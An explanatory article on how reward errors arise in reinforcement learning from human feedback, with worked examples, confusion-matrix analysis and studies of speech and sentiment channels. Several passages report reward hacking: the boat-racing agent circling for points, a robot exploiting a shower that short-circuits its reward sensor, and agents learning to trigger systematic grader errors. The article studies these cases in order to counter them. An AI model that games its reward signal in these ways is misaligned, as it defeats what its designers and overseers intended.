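# Noisy human feedback in reinforcement learning: how reward errors arise, how they are measured and how much agents tolerate

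## How a person's reaction becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the textbook version, the reward comes from the task itself, such as a game score, a distance covered or a battery charged. For many tasks nobody can write down such a score, and a person judges the agent's behaviour instead by pressing a button, speaking, gesturing or clicking a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. The learning algorithm needs a number, so software converts what the sensor or screen recorded into one. When that software makes a mistake, the agent learns from a reward the person never meant to give.

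The intended reward is the number the agent would get if the person's judgement arrived unaltered. The received reward is the number the agent actually gets. The feedback channel is everything between the person's reaction and the received reward, and reward noise is any difference between the intended and received rewards.

### States, actions and values

A robot is in a corridor with two doors. The right door leads to an old socket that half charges its battery, which gives an immediate reward of 0.5. The left door leads to a hallway, which gives no reward, but one step further on is a proper charging dock that gives a reward of 1. The robot's state is its situation, such as being in the corridor or in the hallway. Its actions include going left and going right, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a set of probabilities.

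A robot that looked only at the next reward would go right. Reinforcement learning algorithms look at value instead, the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards under its policy. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the standard form for the value of an action a in a state s:

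Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state)

With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.5 and going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so left is the better door. The robot starts without these values. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates them from experience. After every step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards the sum of the reward just received and γ times the highest current estimate for the next state.

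An action's advantage also matters for human feedback. It is the action's value minus the average value of what the robot would do anyway. If the robot still picks doors by coin toss, the corridor is worth 0.7 on average, so going left has an advantage of +0.2 and going right has an advantage of −0.2.

### Three places where feedback can enter

The simplest method is reward shaping, which adds the person's number, Rʰ, to the task's own reward, R, to give R′ = R + Rʰ. If "well done" counts as +1 and the person says it at the left door, the robot learns faster. But if the channel mistakenly registers "well done" at the right door on every visit, the reward for the right door is then 1.5, compared with 0.9 for the left, and the robot learns to choose the wrong door. A mistake can also change the value of earlier actions. If a false −1 recurs in the hallway, it cancels the dock's reward, the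 value of going left drops to 0, and the robot learns to avoid the left door even though nobody criticised it.

In reward shaping, extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a classical result restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026). Here Φ is a fixed score for each state, s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. Nothing makes raw human praise take that form, so a wrong +1 can change what the agent learns to do as well as how fast it learns.

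Policy shaping treats the reaction as evidence about which action is correct instead of adding it to a reward. In the 2013 Bayesian method of Griffith and colleagues, the agent derives one set of action probabilities from task rewards and another from the feedback, then multiplies them. If the robot's experience favours the right door by 0.6 to 0.4 and the person's feedback favours the left by 0.8 to 0.2, the products are 0.12 for right and 0.32 for left. After rescaling, the robot goes left about 73% of the time. A wrong label weakens the evidence for one action in one state but does not change the values of earlier states. Najar and Chetouani report that the method outperformed reward shaping and two other ways of combining the signals, but *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the feedback in those experiments came from a simulated oracle, not from people.

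The remaining option is to train a reward model, a program that predicts the feedback a person would give. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to the trainer's past reactions, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, used to train many chatbots, also trains a reward model, usually from people's choices between two answers. A reward model reduces the amount of feedback people have to give, because it can score behaviour that no person has looked at. But because the model generalises, if the channel consistently records the wrong reaction to one kind of situation, the model will predict the same error in similar situations.

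These categories overlap. Knox and Stone also tried adding TAMER's predictions to the task reward, with a weight that shrinks over time, so that a reward model provides the shaping reward.

### Following one "well done"

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the channel as a translation algorithm. It takes a raw measurement, such as a sound recording, and returns a value and a target, which is the stretch of behaviour the value is about. The translation can be trivial for a button or a slider, where the measurement is already the value, but not for speech. According to Metz and colleagues, most existing machine-learning work assumes the trivial case.

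The robot has just gone through the left door, and its trainer says "well done".

A microphone turns the sound into a waveform. If the trainer has turned away or the motors are loud, the recording may be unusable, and most simple systems then send the algorithm a zero. The algorithm cannot distinguish this missing feedback from a trainer's deliberate silence.

Next, speech recognition turns the waveform into text. "Well done" may come out as "well, don't", two near-identical sounds with opposite meanings.

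Then a program has to interpret the words. Sarcasm can mislead it, because "well done" after the robot has knocked over a vase means the reverse, and a transcript doesn't record the tone of voice that would reveal this. Kim and Scassellati's 2007 system instead classified the melody and stress of the voice as approval or disapproval, which avoids this problem but ignores the words.

The system then converts the reaction into a number. In an example from Metz and colleagues, a sentiment classifier labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and these labels become +1, −1 or 0. A mumbled "fine, I suppose" and a delighted "well done" can both become +1, so the conversion discards how pleased the person was.

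Last, the system must attach the number to an action, which is difficult because people react late. If a person takes a second and a half to see the door open, form an opinion and finish speaking, a robot that makes two decisions a second has made three more by then. If the third was a bump against the door frame, a system that credits the latest action rewards the bump. According to Najar and Chetouani, TAMER spread each human reward over the preceding actions within a fixed time window, so the right action shares the credit with neighbouring actions.

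In most systems, a programmer fixes these translations in advance. Najar and Chetouani object that this takes expert skill for every new task and stops teachers from using their own signals. The agent can instead learn what a person's signals mean, for instance by checking which interpretation fits one of several tasks it already knows about. Teachers can then use their own signals, but the risk of error comes from the agent's statistical inference instead of the programmer's fixed translations.

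### Whose mistake it was

Suppose the robot goes right and receives +1. The trainer may have mistakenly believed that the dock was on the right and praised the robot. This is teacher error, a wrong judgement that the channel transmitted correctly. Or the trainer may have said "no, not there" and the classifier returned a positive label, which is channel error. The learning algorithm receives +1 in both cases, but only the second is reward noise as defined above, because in the first the intended and received rewards agree.

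Metz and colleagues list human error, the accuracy of the translation and uncertainty in the sensor as separate feedback qualities. Comparing the received number with what the person reports having meant reveals channel error. Detecting teacher error requires an outside standard, such as a set of cases with known correct answers. Asking for feedback on the same behaviour several times, which Metz and colleagues suggest as a check on consistency, shows how much the numbers vary but not at which stage the variation arose.

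The distinction decides which repair can work. A better speech recogniser does nothing for a trainer who has the doors mixed up, and a panel of five experts does nothing for a microphone that cuts out. Sometimes teacher error stops being well defined at all: Metz and colleagues point out that for matters of taste a true reward may not exist. Channel error survives even there, since a person can still say whether the system took down their opinion correctly. (Its usual summary is a pair of error rates, one for bad actions that earn praise and one for good actions that do not.)

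### Feedback that arrives intact and still misleads

All this assumes that the person meant to grade the action just performed. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption with a reward channel that left almost no room for misreading. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie used ordinary Q-learning in a world of about 10,000 states. At any moment the trainer could drag a mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to mark the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm ignored these marks, which were only there to show the researchers what the trainers had in mind.

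Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do, although the instructions called the rewards feedback and said that they could not direct her. An object reward meant as a grade for past behaviour should have concerned the object Sophie had last used, but for 8 people, fewer than half of the object rewards did. The researchers also argued that rewarding an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf made no sense as a grade when Sophie was facing the shelf. Fifteen of the 18 participants did this, apparently to tell her to pick it up next.

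The interviews support that reading for some participants, who said they had used object rewards to point at the next object. Others said they never understood what object rewards meant to the agent, so some of those clicks may have come from confusion. People also had no other way to communicate with the agent. Still, Q-learning credits a reward to what the agent has just done, so when a person rewards the bowl before Sophie reaches for it, the reward is credited to the wrong action. A better sensor would not fix this error, because the agent already receives exactly the number the person sent.

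It is less clear how much harm this does. Only one participant failed to teach Sophie the task. In a second study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (the same main title as the first), Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to take guidance into account and reported significant improvements on several measures. Najar and Chetouani take this as a sign that guidance sent through the reward channel hurts learning. That may be part of the reason, but an agent that accepts guidance also gets information it lacked before, which alone could explain the improvements.

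Thomaz and colleagues found a second departure from the textbook, a bias toward positive rewards. On average 69.8% of rewards were positive, and the bias was already there in the first quarter of training, before Sophie did much right. People may have wanted to encourage her, or they may have given up on punishment because she showed no reaction to it. Either way, constant encouragement can badly mislead an algorithm that adds up future rewards. If the corridor robot gets 0.5 at every step just for trying, then with γ = 0.9 pacing up and down forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, while going straight to the dock is worth 1.85, encouragement included. Knox and Stone compared discount factors for human reward and found that zero worked best. With γ = 0 the agent treats each reaction as a judgment of one action and has nothing to gain by pacing.

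People also change how they teach during training, whereas a textbook reward function stays fixed. Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action, which averaged 0.77 over the session, rose through the first three quarters of training, although they had expected trainers to tire and send fewer. Participants explained that they had realised their feedback was working.

Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 result by MacGlashan and colleagues that trainers also tend to judge improvement against the learner's current ability, so the same action can earn different feedback on different days. An advantage changes in the same way. When the corridor robot chose at random, going left had an advantage of +0.2. Once it goes left nine times in ten, the corridor's average value rises to 0.86, the advantage of going left shrinks to 0.04, and the advantage of going right is −0.36. A trainer who follows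 this pattern praises the correct door less and less, even with no misjudgments or channel errors. An algorithm that treats the praise as reward will lower its estimate of the door's value. MacGlashan's algorithm, COACH, instead uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage in the policy update. Its convergence guarantee depends on trainers grading relative to current ability, so it does not cover a trainer who praises every correct choice equally.

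## Kinds of reward error and a model of the noisy channel

Even if the trainer grades every action exactly as the learning algorithm assumes, the channel can still corrupt the grade, and the damage depends on how the grade is corrupted.

### Flipped, missing, mis-scaled and late rewards

The plainest fault is a flip: the trainer approves and the algorithm receives the number for disapproval, or the reverse.

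Missing feedback is often milder. If the microphone misses a random fifth of all remarks and the software sends 0 in their place, praise is worth 0.8 on average instead of 1, and criticism −0.8 instead of −1, so the two are still far apart. Missing feedback does more harm when the microphone misses one kind of remark more often than the other. If it misses half of a trainer's murmured praise but only a tenth of the shouted criticism, praise is worth 0.5 on average and criticism −0.9. An action that deserves praise six times in ten and criticism the other four then averages 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.06, so a robot that can earn 0 by standing still will do that instead.

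A mis-scaled reward has the wrong size. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) models this by dividing the range of possible rewards into equal intervals. An error moves a reward up or down by a whole number of intervals, and each move has a fixed probability. With rewards from 0 to 1 and five intervals, an error of two intervals upward turns a reward of 0.5 into 0.9.

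A late reward has the right size but lands on the wrong action. The harm depends on what the robot is doing. If it repeats one action, a delay of one step changes almost nothing, because the neighbouring action deserves the same reward. If it alternates between good and bad actions, the same delay gives every action the opposite of the reward it deserves. TAMER divides each reward among recent actions using a probability curve for how long people take to respond. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the curve drew on research into response times in visual search. *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) gives the resulting training error as u(t) × (received reward − predicted reward)², where the weight u(t) is large for actions that the trainer was probably reacting to and small for the rest.

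### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if its chance depends only on the intended reward. A microphone that garbles one remark in ten, whoever is speaking and whatever the robot has just done, makes random errors. An error is systematic if its chance also depends on something else, such as an accent, the echo in one room or a turn of phrase, so it recurs whenever that thing does. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use nearly the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of the programs that grade language models' answers during training. They add that the distinction matters because an agent can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

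Errors are symmetric if the channel scores bad actions as good exactly as often as it scores good actions as bad. Real channels often make one of these errors more than the other, and either imbalance can come from random or systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

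### Variation that is not reward noise

In some tasks, the correct reward varies by chance. If the old socket behind the right door has a loose contact and charges the battery on only four visits in five, the robot correctly receives nothing on the fifth visit. If the socket always works but the charge meter fails to register one visit in five, the robot receives the same stream of rewards, but the missing ones are errors. This ambiguity limits the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020), which estimates a channel's error rates from repeated rewards and uses them to correct the reward. The estimation procedure only covers tasks in which the same action in the same state always has the same correct reward. In other tasks, the rewards alone are not enough to distinguish a faulty channel from chance in the task, so someone has to check the battery itself.

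People also disagree about which actions deserve reward. One member of a household wants the robot to charge in the hallway and another finds it in the way there, so the same action earns +1 from one and −1 from the other. Even if the software records both opinions perfectly, their average, 0, matches neither. Wang and colleagues count differences between instructors as a source of noise, which makes sense only if there is one correct reward from which the instructors deviate. If there is no such reward, better sensors and more repetition only measure the disagreement more precisely.

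A badly chosen goal can also look like noise. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The designers had rewarded points when they wanted the boat to finish the course. Some researchers count such cases as reward corruption because they compare the received reward with what the designers ultimately wanted. But the score counter worked, so the channel introduced no error into the reward the designers had specified.

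### The confusion matrix and J

For rewards that are either 0 (bad) or 1 (good), two numbers describe all random errors. The false positive rate ρ+ is the share of bad actions that the channel scores as good. The false negative rate ρ− is the share of good actions that it scores as bad. A confusion matrix sets out the chances of each outcome, with one row for each intended reward:

| | Received 0 | Received 1 |
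|---|---|---|
| Intended 0 | 1 − ρ+ | ρ+ |
| Intended 1 | ρ− | 1 − ρ− |

Notation varies between papers. Wang and colleagues write e+ for the chance that a good reward turns bad, which is ρ− in the table.

The average received reward is just the chance of receiving a 1. For a bad action this is ρ+, and for a good action it is 1 − ρ−. The difference between them is

J = (1 − ρ−) − ρ+ = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

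The average therefore starts at ρ+ and rises by J when the intended reward goes from 0 to 1. One line covers both cases, where E[received | intended] means the average received reward for a given intended reward:

E[received | intended] = ρ+ + J × intended

If a noisy channel gives 10% of bad actions a reward of 1 instead of 0, and 30% of good actions a reward of 0 instead of 1, bad actions average 0.1 and good actions average 0.7. The difference between these averages, which statisticians call Youden's index (J), is 0.6, compared with 1 without noise.

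When J is above zero, good actions still earn more than bad ones on average, so an agent that collects enough rewards can tell them apart. The gap between good and bad shrinks in proportion to J, but the scatter of individual rewards does not, so the number of rewards needed grows roughly as 1/J². Halving J therefore requires about four times as much feedback. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same 1/J² factor for Q-learning with their corrected rewards.

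At J = 0 the received reward contains no information about the action. A coin toss has J = 0, and so does software that returns 1 whatever the trainer says, since ρ+ is then 1 and ρ− is 0. Accuracy can be high even when J = 0. If nine in ten of the robot's actions are good, software that always returns 1 is right 90% of the time, but the robot can't learn from its rewards.

When J is negative, bad actions earn more than good ones, so the agent behaves worse as it learns better. This might happen when a classifier takes a habitually sarcastic trainer literally. If someone notices the problem, a negative J is easier to fix than a J of zero, because swapping the labels turns −0.6 into 0.6 but leaves zero unchanged. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three outcomes for a common way of training language models and reports coding experiments in which the boundary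 was at zero, as predicted.

### Several stages in a row

Suppose that one stage of the channel turns the intended 0 or 1 into an intermediate 0 or 1, and another turns that into the received reward. Write ρ₁+ and J₁ for the earlier stage, ρ₂+ and J₂ for the later one. If the later stage's errors depend only on the intermediate value, the formula applies twice:

E[received | intended] = ρ₂+ + J₂ × (ρ₁+ + J₁ × intended) = (ρ₂+ + J₂ρ₁+) + J₁J₂ × intended

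So the J of the whole chain is the product of the J of each stage. For example, if symmetric flips of 10% are followed by symmetric flips of 5%, the stages have J = 0.8 and J = 0.9, and the chain has J = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Counting the errors directly gives the same answer. The reward arrives wrong if exactly one stage flips it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, and a single flip rate of 14% has J = 1 − 0.14 − 0.14 = 0.72. The combined rate is slightly below 15%, the sum of the two rates, because in one case in 200 both stages flip the reward and the errors cancel.

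Silverman (1955), in *On binary channels and their cascades*, studied such chains by comparing two-symbol channels that can each carry the same amount of information on their own. Of the channels he compared, symmetric ones carried the most when connected in series, unless that amount was small.

The product rule depends on the stages failing independently, but a slurred sentence may cause errors in both the recogniser and the classifier. If the later stage's 5% of flips all fell on remarks the earlier stage had already flipped, they would correct half of the earlier errors, leaving 5% of rewards wrong and J = 0.9. If the two stages never failed on the same remark, 15% would be wrong and J would be 0.7. A speech recogniser also produces text rather than a 0 or 1, and the text contains clues that a single digit would lose. With more than two possible values, the confusion matrices of successive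 stages still multiply, but a single J can't summarise the result.

### When random noise changes the best policy

People often say that random noise slows learning without changing what the agent eventually learns. For 0/1 rewards and a positive J, the formula seems to prove this, because the noise multiplies every average reward by J and adds ρ+. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the optimal policy, as *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states for optimal control.

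This holds only if "all of them" means the same number of rewards for every policy. If the right door is closed, the robot can either pace up and down in the corridor or go through the left door to the dock. The intended reward is 1 for docking and 0 for any other step, and the episode (one run of the task) ends at the dock. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the dock is worth 0.9 and pacing forever is worth 0.

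With symmetric flips of 10%, each wrong or neutral step earns 0.1 on average and docking earns 0.9. Going straight to the dock returns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, while pacing forever returns 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The robot should now pace, even though the errors are random and symmetric and J is as high as 0.8. With these numbers, any flip rate above one in eleven makes pacing the better choice.

The constant ρ+ causes the problem because a robot that stays out of the dock keeps collecting it. If the channel kept sending the same false 0.1 per step after docking, the robot would collect the constant either way. Docking would then be worth 1.72 and pacing 1, a difference of 0.72, which is exactly J times the original difference of 0.9.

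The rule that extra reward is harmless if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leads to the same conclusion. A constant ρ+ has this form if Φ equals −ρ+/(1 − γ) in every state. But Φ has to be 0 at the end of an episode, because no reward follows, so the constant doesn't have this form on the step that ends the episode.

Scoring bad actions as −1 instead of 0 changes the constant from ρ+ to ρ+ − ρ−, which is zero when the two error rates are equal. A higher rate of false praise favours long episodes, while a higher rate of false criticism favours short ones, including episodes that end early because the agent fails.

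Trainers who mostly praise create the same surplus even when the channel adds no error, a problem that Knox and Stone call "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Some people hardly vary their reward. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) cites a study by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept praising an agent that was playing Tetris terribly. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy of an endless task unchanged, but the algorithm may still fail to find that policy. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone found that generally positive reward caused problems even in endless tasks if the algorithm updated states near the agent more often than distant ones.

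Noise causes a different problem when human reward is added to a task's own reward, because it shrinks differences in the human reward but not in the task reward. Suppose the right door is open again and the robot makes a single choice. Going right to the socket gives a task reward of 0.5, and going left gives no immediate task reward. The trainer, who knows about the dock, gives 1 for left and 0 for right. Without noise, left wins by 1 to 0.5. With symmetric flips of 30%, J is 0.4, and the average total reward is 0.7 for left and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for right. The noise adds a constant 0.3 to both options, which cancels, but it also shrinks the trainer's preference for left from 1 to 0.4, which is less than the socket's 0.5. The robot would keep going left only if J were above 0.5.

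Noise affects the weighting of human reward in TAMER+RL, which combines TAMER with a task reward. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes how TAMER+RL's inventors began with eight ways of combining the two and narrowed them down to four, including reward shaping. If a designer gives human reward a weight w in reward shaping, noise reduces the effective weight to w × J, so a weight tuned on cleaner feedback will be too small when the feedback is noisier.

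The formula can also fail when there are more than two reward levels. It works for 0 and 1 because two points always lie on a straight line, but three points may not. Suppose a trainer's reactions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The software scores every calm "fine" as 1 instead of 0.5, and it recognizes only half of the delighted shrieks, scoring the rest as 0 instead of 1. An acceptable action then averages 1 and an excellent one averages 0.5. These errors are random by the definition above, since their probabilities depend only on the intended reward, yet they reverse the order of the two actions. Chen and colleagues chose their interval model partly because it can represent such changes. They describe the cases in which noise preserves the best policy as limited, and give a positive scaling plus a constant as an example.

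### Repeating the judgement

If a channel makes random errors at a rate e, asking for the same judgement three times and taking the majority helps. The majority is right if all three judgements arrive correctly or exactly two do:

(1 − e)³ + 3(1 − e)²e

When 20% of judgements are flipped, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384), compared with 80% for a single judgement. At 40% flips, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (0.216 + 0.432), compared with 60%. Using five judgements raises these figures to 94.2% and 68.3%. At 40% flips, it takes around 40 judgements for the majority to be right 90% of the time, and few trainers would be willing to give that many.

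Q-learning gets some of this benefit without a formal vote. Each visit to a state and action moves the estimate only slightly, so random errors on different visits tend to cancel. The trainer still has to provide the reactions but can spread them over the whole of training.

The calculation assumes that errors in different judgements are independent. A channel can also have a 20% error rate because it always misreads the same fifth of the trainer's phrases and reads the rest correctly. If it misreads "well done" as "well, don't", it will do so every time the trainer repeats the phrase. The majority of three repetitions is therefore right 80% of the time, the same as a single judgement, and more repetitions don't help.

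Using different phrases, or adding a button to the microphone, can help if the new signal doesn't fail in the same way as the old one. The number of sources doesn't reliably show whether they fail independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, judging the same answers, were worth only about two independent votes.

Learning can also make a systematic error more common. Suppose the channel recognises "well done" at the left door nine times in ten, but always records "no, not there" at the right door as praise. If a robot initially goes right on one visit in ten, 19% of its rewards are wrong. The recorded reward averages 0.9 at the left door and 1 at the right, so the robot goes right more and more often. Once it always goes right, every reward it receives is wrong. Someone who measured the 19% error rate before training might have thought the channel good enough.

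### The corrupt reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) gave systematic errors a formal treatment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

The subscript means that the function can differ from state to state, and in most states it may leave the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the function for the shower returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The function is deterministic, so a state that gives a wrong number gives the same one every time, and averaging cannot remove the error.

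"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. Its main negative result is that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one world the channel is accurate, so these are the true rewards. In the mirror world the true rewards are swapped and the channel inverts them, so the robot observes the same numbers. If it spends 100 steps in the shower, it earns a true reward of 100 in the first world and 0 in the mirror world. Spending all its time in the kitchen reverses the result, and dividing its time equally earns 50 in each. The two totals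 always add up to 100, so no policy can do well in both worlds. The robot cannot tell from the received rewards alone whether J is 1 or −1, so it needs information from outside the channel.

Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that rule out most of these worlds. They assume that designers may have guaranteed that some states are safe, such as those in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining states have false rewards. They also considered assuming that the gap between true and observed reward is small everywhere, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the agent observes the maximum reward when the true reward is very low.

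Limiting the number of corrupt states does not guarantee that an ordinary agent will perform well. Even in an easy environment, where the agent can reach and stay in any state and many states have high rewards, its average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Two corrupt states are enough to cause this, if the state that looks best is nearly worthless and the one that looks worst is actually the best. An agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true rewards, instead of maximising them, can do just as badly because it has no data showing which states are corrupt. These are worst cases constructed to defeat the agent, and they do not predict how often a real robot would meet one.

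One way to get around corrupt rewards is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its sensor short-circuits. If it can ask a person in the kitchen instead, the shower cannot distort the answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. At most q of those observations can be wrong, so most are correct. With one corrupt state, three viewpoints are enough. A majority vote works here, unlike repeating a misheard phrase, because the observations come from different states and a corrupt state affects only the observations made from it.

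This also limits the result, which suits a sensor that fails only in particular locations. A recogniser that misreads "well done" in every room corrupts every viewpoint, as does a trainer who holds the same mistaken belief everywhere. Everitt and colleagues accept that an irrational supervisor or a wrong evaluation probably needs different assumptions.

Where no second viewpoint exists, the paper proposes quantilisation: the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest. If false rewards are rare and good states are common, the agent will probably pick a good state. In the easy environment described above, with 0.1% of states corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06.

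They tested this in a small grid world with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, it observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. The best quantilising agent observed about the same reward and earned a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. With a single goal tile, the quantilising agent earned 0.38 with the best of the three thresholds tested and 0.05 with the worst, so the method depends heavily on having several good options and a suitable threshold.

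*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that the corruption is "spiky", which roughly means that false rewards differ sharply from the rewards of nearby states. Its algorithm detects the corrupt states, after which any common reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the optimal policy. This worked in two simple grid worlds. A short-circuit in one shower fits the assumption well, but a noisy motor that drowns out praise across half the house fits it much less well because neighbouring states are wrong in the same way.

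## Spoken feedback: speech recognition and sentiment scoring

When a trainer speaks to a robot, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a second program turns them into a number. The recogniser may get words wrong, and the second program may give the wrong number even when the transcript is correct.

### A table of words and rewards

A lookup table is the simplest way to turn words into rewards. In *Dynamic Reward Shaping* (2010), Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda taught a robot navigation tasks while a person commented aloud. The recogniser had a vocabulary of about 250 words, and the researchers fixed rewards for some of them in advance, such as +50 for "excellent" and −10 for "bad".

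The robot learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next instead of the highest value available. After each step it updates its estimate for the last action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [R + F + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the task's own reward, and F is the number from the table, or 0 if the trainer says nothing. The next state and action are s′ and a′, and α is a small number that sets how far each update moves the estimate. Because this is reward shaping, a misheard word directly affects the action's estimated value.

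Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues argued informally that if most of the spoken rewards in each state agree with the goal, the robot will still learn the task, but more slowly, because later remarks have to undo the errors. For a single choice, this is sound if praise and criticism have the same size, but it can fail with the table above. Suppose the trainer says "bad" five times about the same wrong turn and the recogniser mistakes one of these for "excellent". Although four of the five rewards are correct, the average is (4 × −10 + 50) / 5 = +2, so the wrong turn is rewarded on balance. A recogniser with 250 words to choose from will rarely make exactly that mistake, but when praise has five times the weight of criticism, a few such mistakes are enough to make the average reward positive.

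Despite recognition noise of about 20% in the experiments, spoken feedback cut the average learning time over four tasks from 93 minutes to 24. Learning took about 70% longer with recognition errors than without them (13 minutes against 7.6), but the researchers made this comparison on only one task, with three repetitions, which is too little data to tell whether the ratio would hold elsewhere.

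A fixed list of phrases can also help repair recognition errors. Cruz, Twiefel and colleagues (2015), in *Interactive reinforcement learning through speech guidance in a domestic scenario*, trained a robot to clean by giving it spoken instructions through five different microphones. They reported that the system withstood the wrong instructions that recognition errors produced. Jeon, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot*, describe the system as comparing each transcript with a list of known sentences by Levenshtein distance, the number of letter insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one text into another. If the list contains "well done" and the recogniser writes "well dont", the system can restore the praise because the two differ by only one letter. But if the trainer actually said "well, don't", the same repair turns a warning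 into praise. The cleaning robot could also anticipate which actions were possible at a given moment, which may partly explain its robustness.

### From a sentence to a number

If a system looks up a trainer's words in a table, it gets no feedback from a word that isn't there, such as "lovely". Jeon and colleagues therefore replaced the table with sentiment analysis, in which a program estimates how positive or negative a text is and so can give any phrase a number.

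A small humanoid robot called NAO lifts a table together with a person and has to keep it level. A camera photographs the table, and a deep Q-network picks one of five movements of the robot's knees. The network is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the picture. The person then comments on the result. Google's speech-to-text service transcribes the comment, and Google's language service scores the transcript between −1 and 1. "Well done" scores 0.8, "fine" 0.6, "try again" −0.5 and "that is not how you do it" −0.699. The system adds the score to the task reward. If the speech-to-text service cannot transcribe the comment, the robot gets only the task reward.

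The task reward is +0.5 for a level table, −0.3 for any other position and −0.5 for a movement that the task does not allow in that situation. Adding two of the phrases gives these totals:

| Result of the action | No comment | "Well done" | "Try again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level table | +0.5 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Table not level | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Movement not allowed | −0.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |

Suppose the robot leaves the table tilted, but the trainer's "well done" for the previous attempt arrives late and is counted towards this one. The total reward is −0.3 + 0.8 = +0.5, the same as the robot earns for levelling the table when nobody speaks.

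Criticizing a success does less harm than praising a failure. A "try again" after a success lowers the total to 0, and "that is not how you do it" lowers it to −0.199, which is still better than the −0.3 for a failure without comment. The task reward is 0.8 higher for success than for failure, so false praise that scores above 0.8 would make a failure look better than a success without comment. Halving every spoken score would avoid this, but it would also halve the effect of correct remarks.

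Jeon and colleagues tested the speech recogniser and the sentiment service on 100 feedback phrases, half of them positive and half negative. The recogniser got 86% of the sentences right, and the sentiment service got 96% right. Multiplying the two figures (0.86 × 0.96 ≈ 83%) does not necessarily give the share of rewards that were correct.

But a faulty transcript can still produce the right reward. If the recogniser transcribes "try again" as "try it again", the score hardly changes. If it fails to transcribe a remark at all, the robot receives no spoken reward, which is usually less harmful than receiving a wrong one. The multiplication is also valid only if the two services fail independently. And the 96% measures how often the sentiment service judged a phrase correctly, not whether 0.6 is the right score for a "fine" that the trainer barely meant.

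The same 83% is therefore consistent with very different numbers of wrong rewards. The recogniser mishears 14 of every 100 remarks. If it drops all 14 and the sentiment service misjudges 4% of the other 86, the robot receives about 3 wrong rewards. If it drops none and every misheard remark is scored with the opposite sign, the robot receives about 17. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that wrong rewards could occur in their experiments but do not count them.

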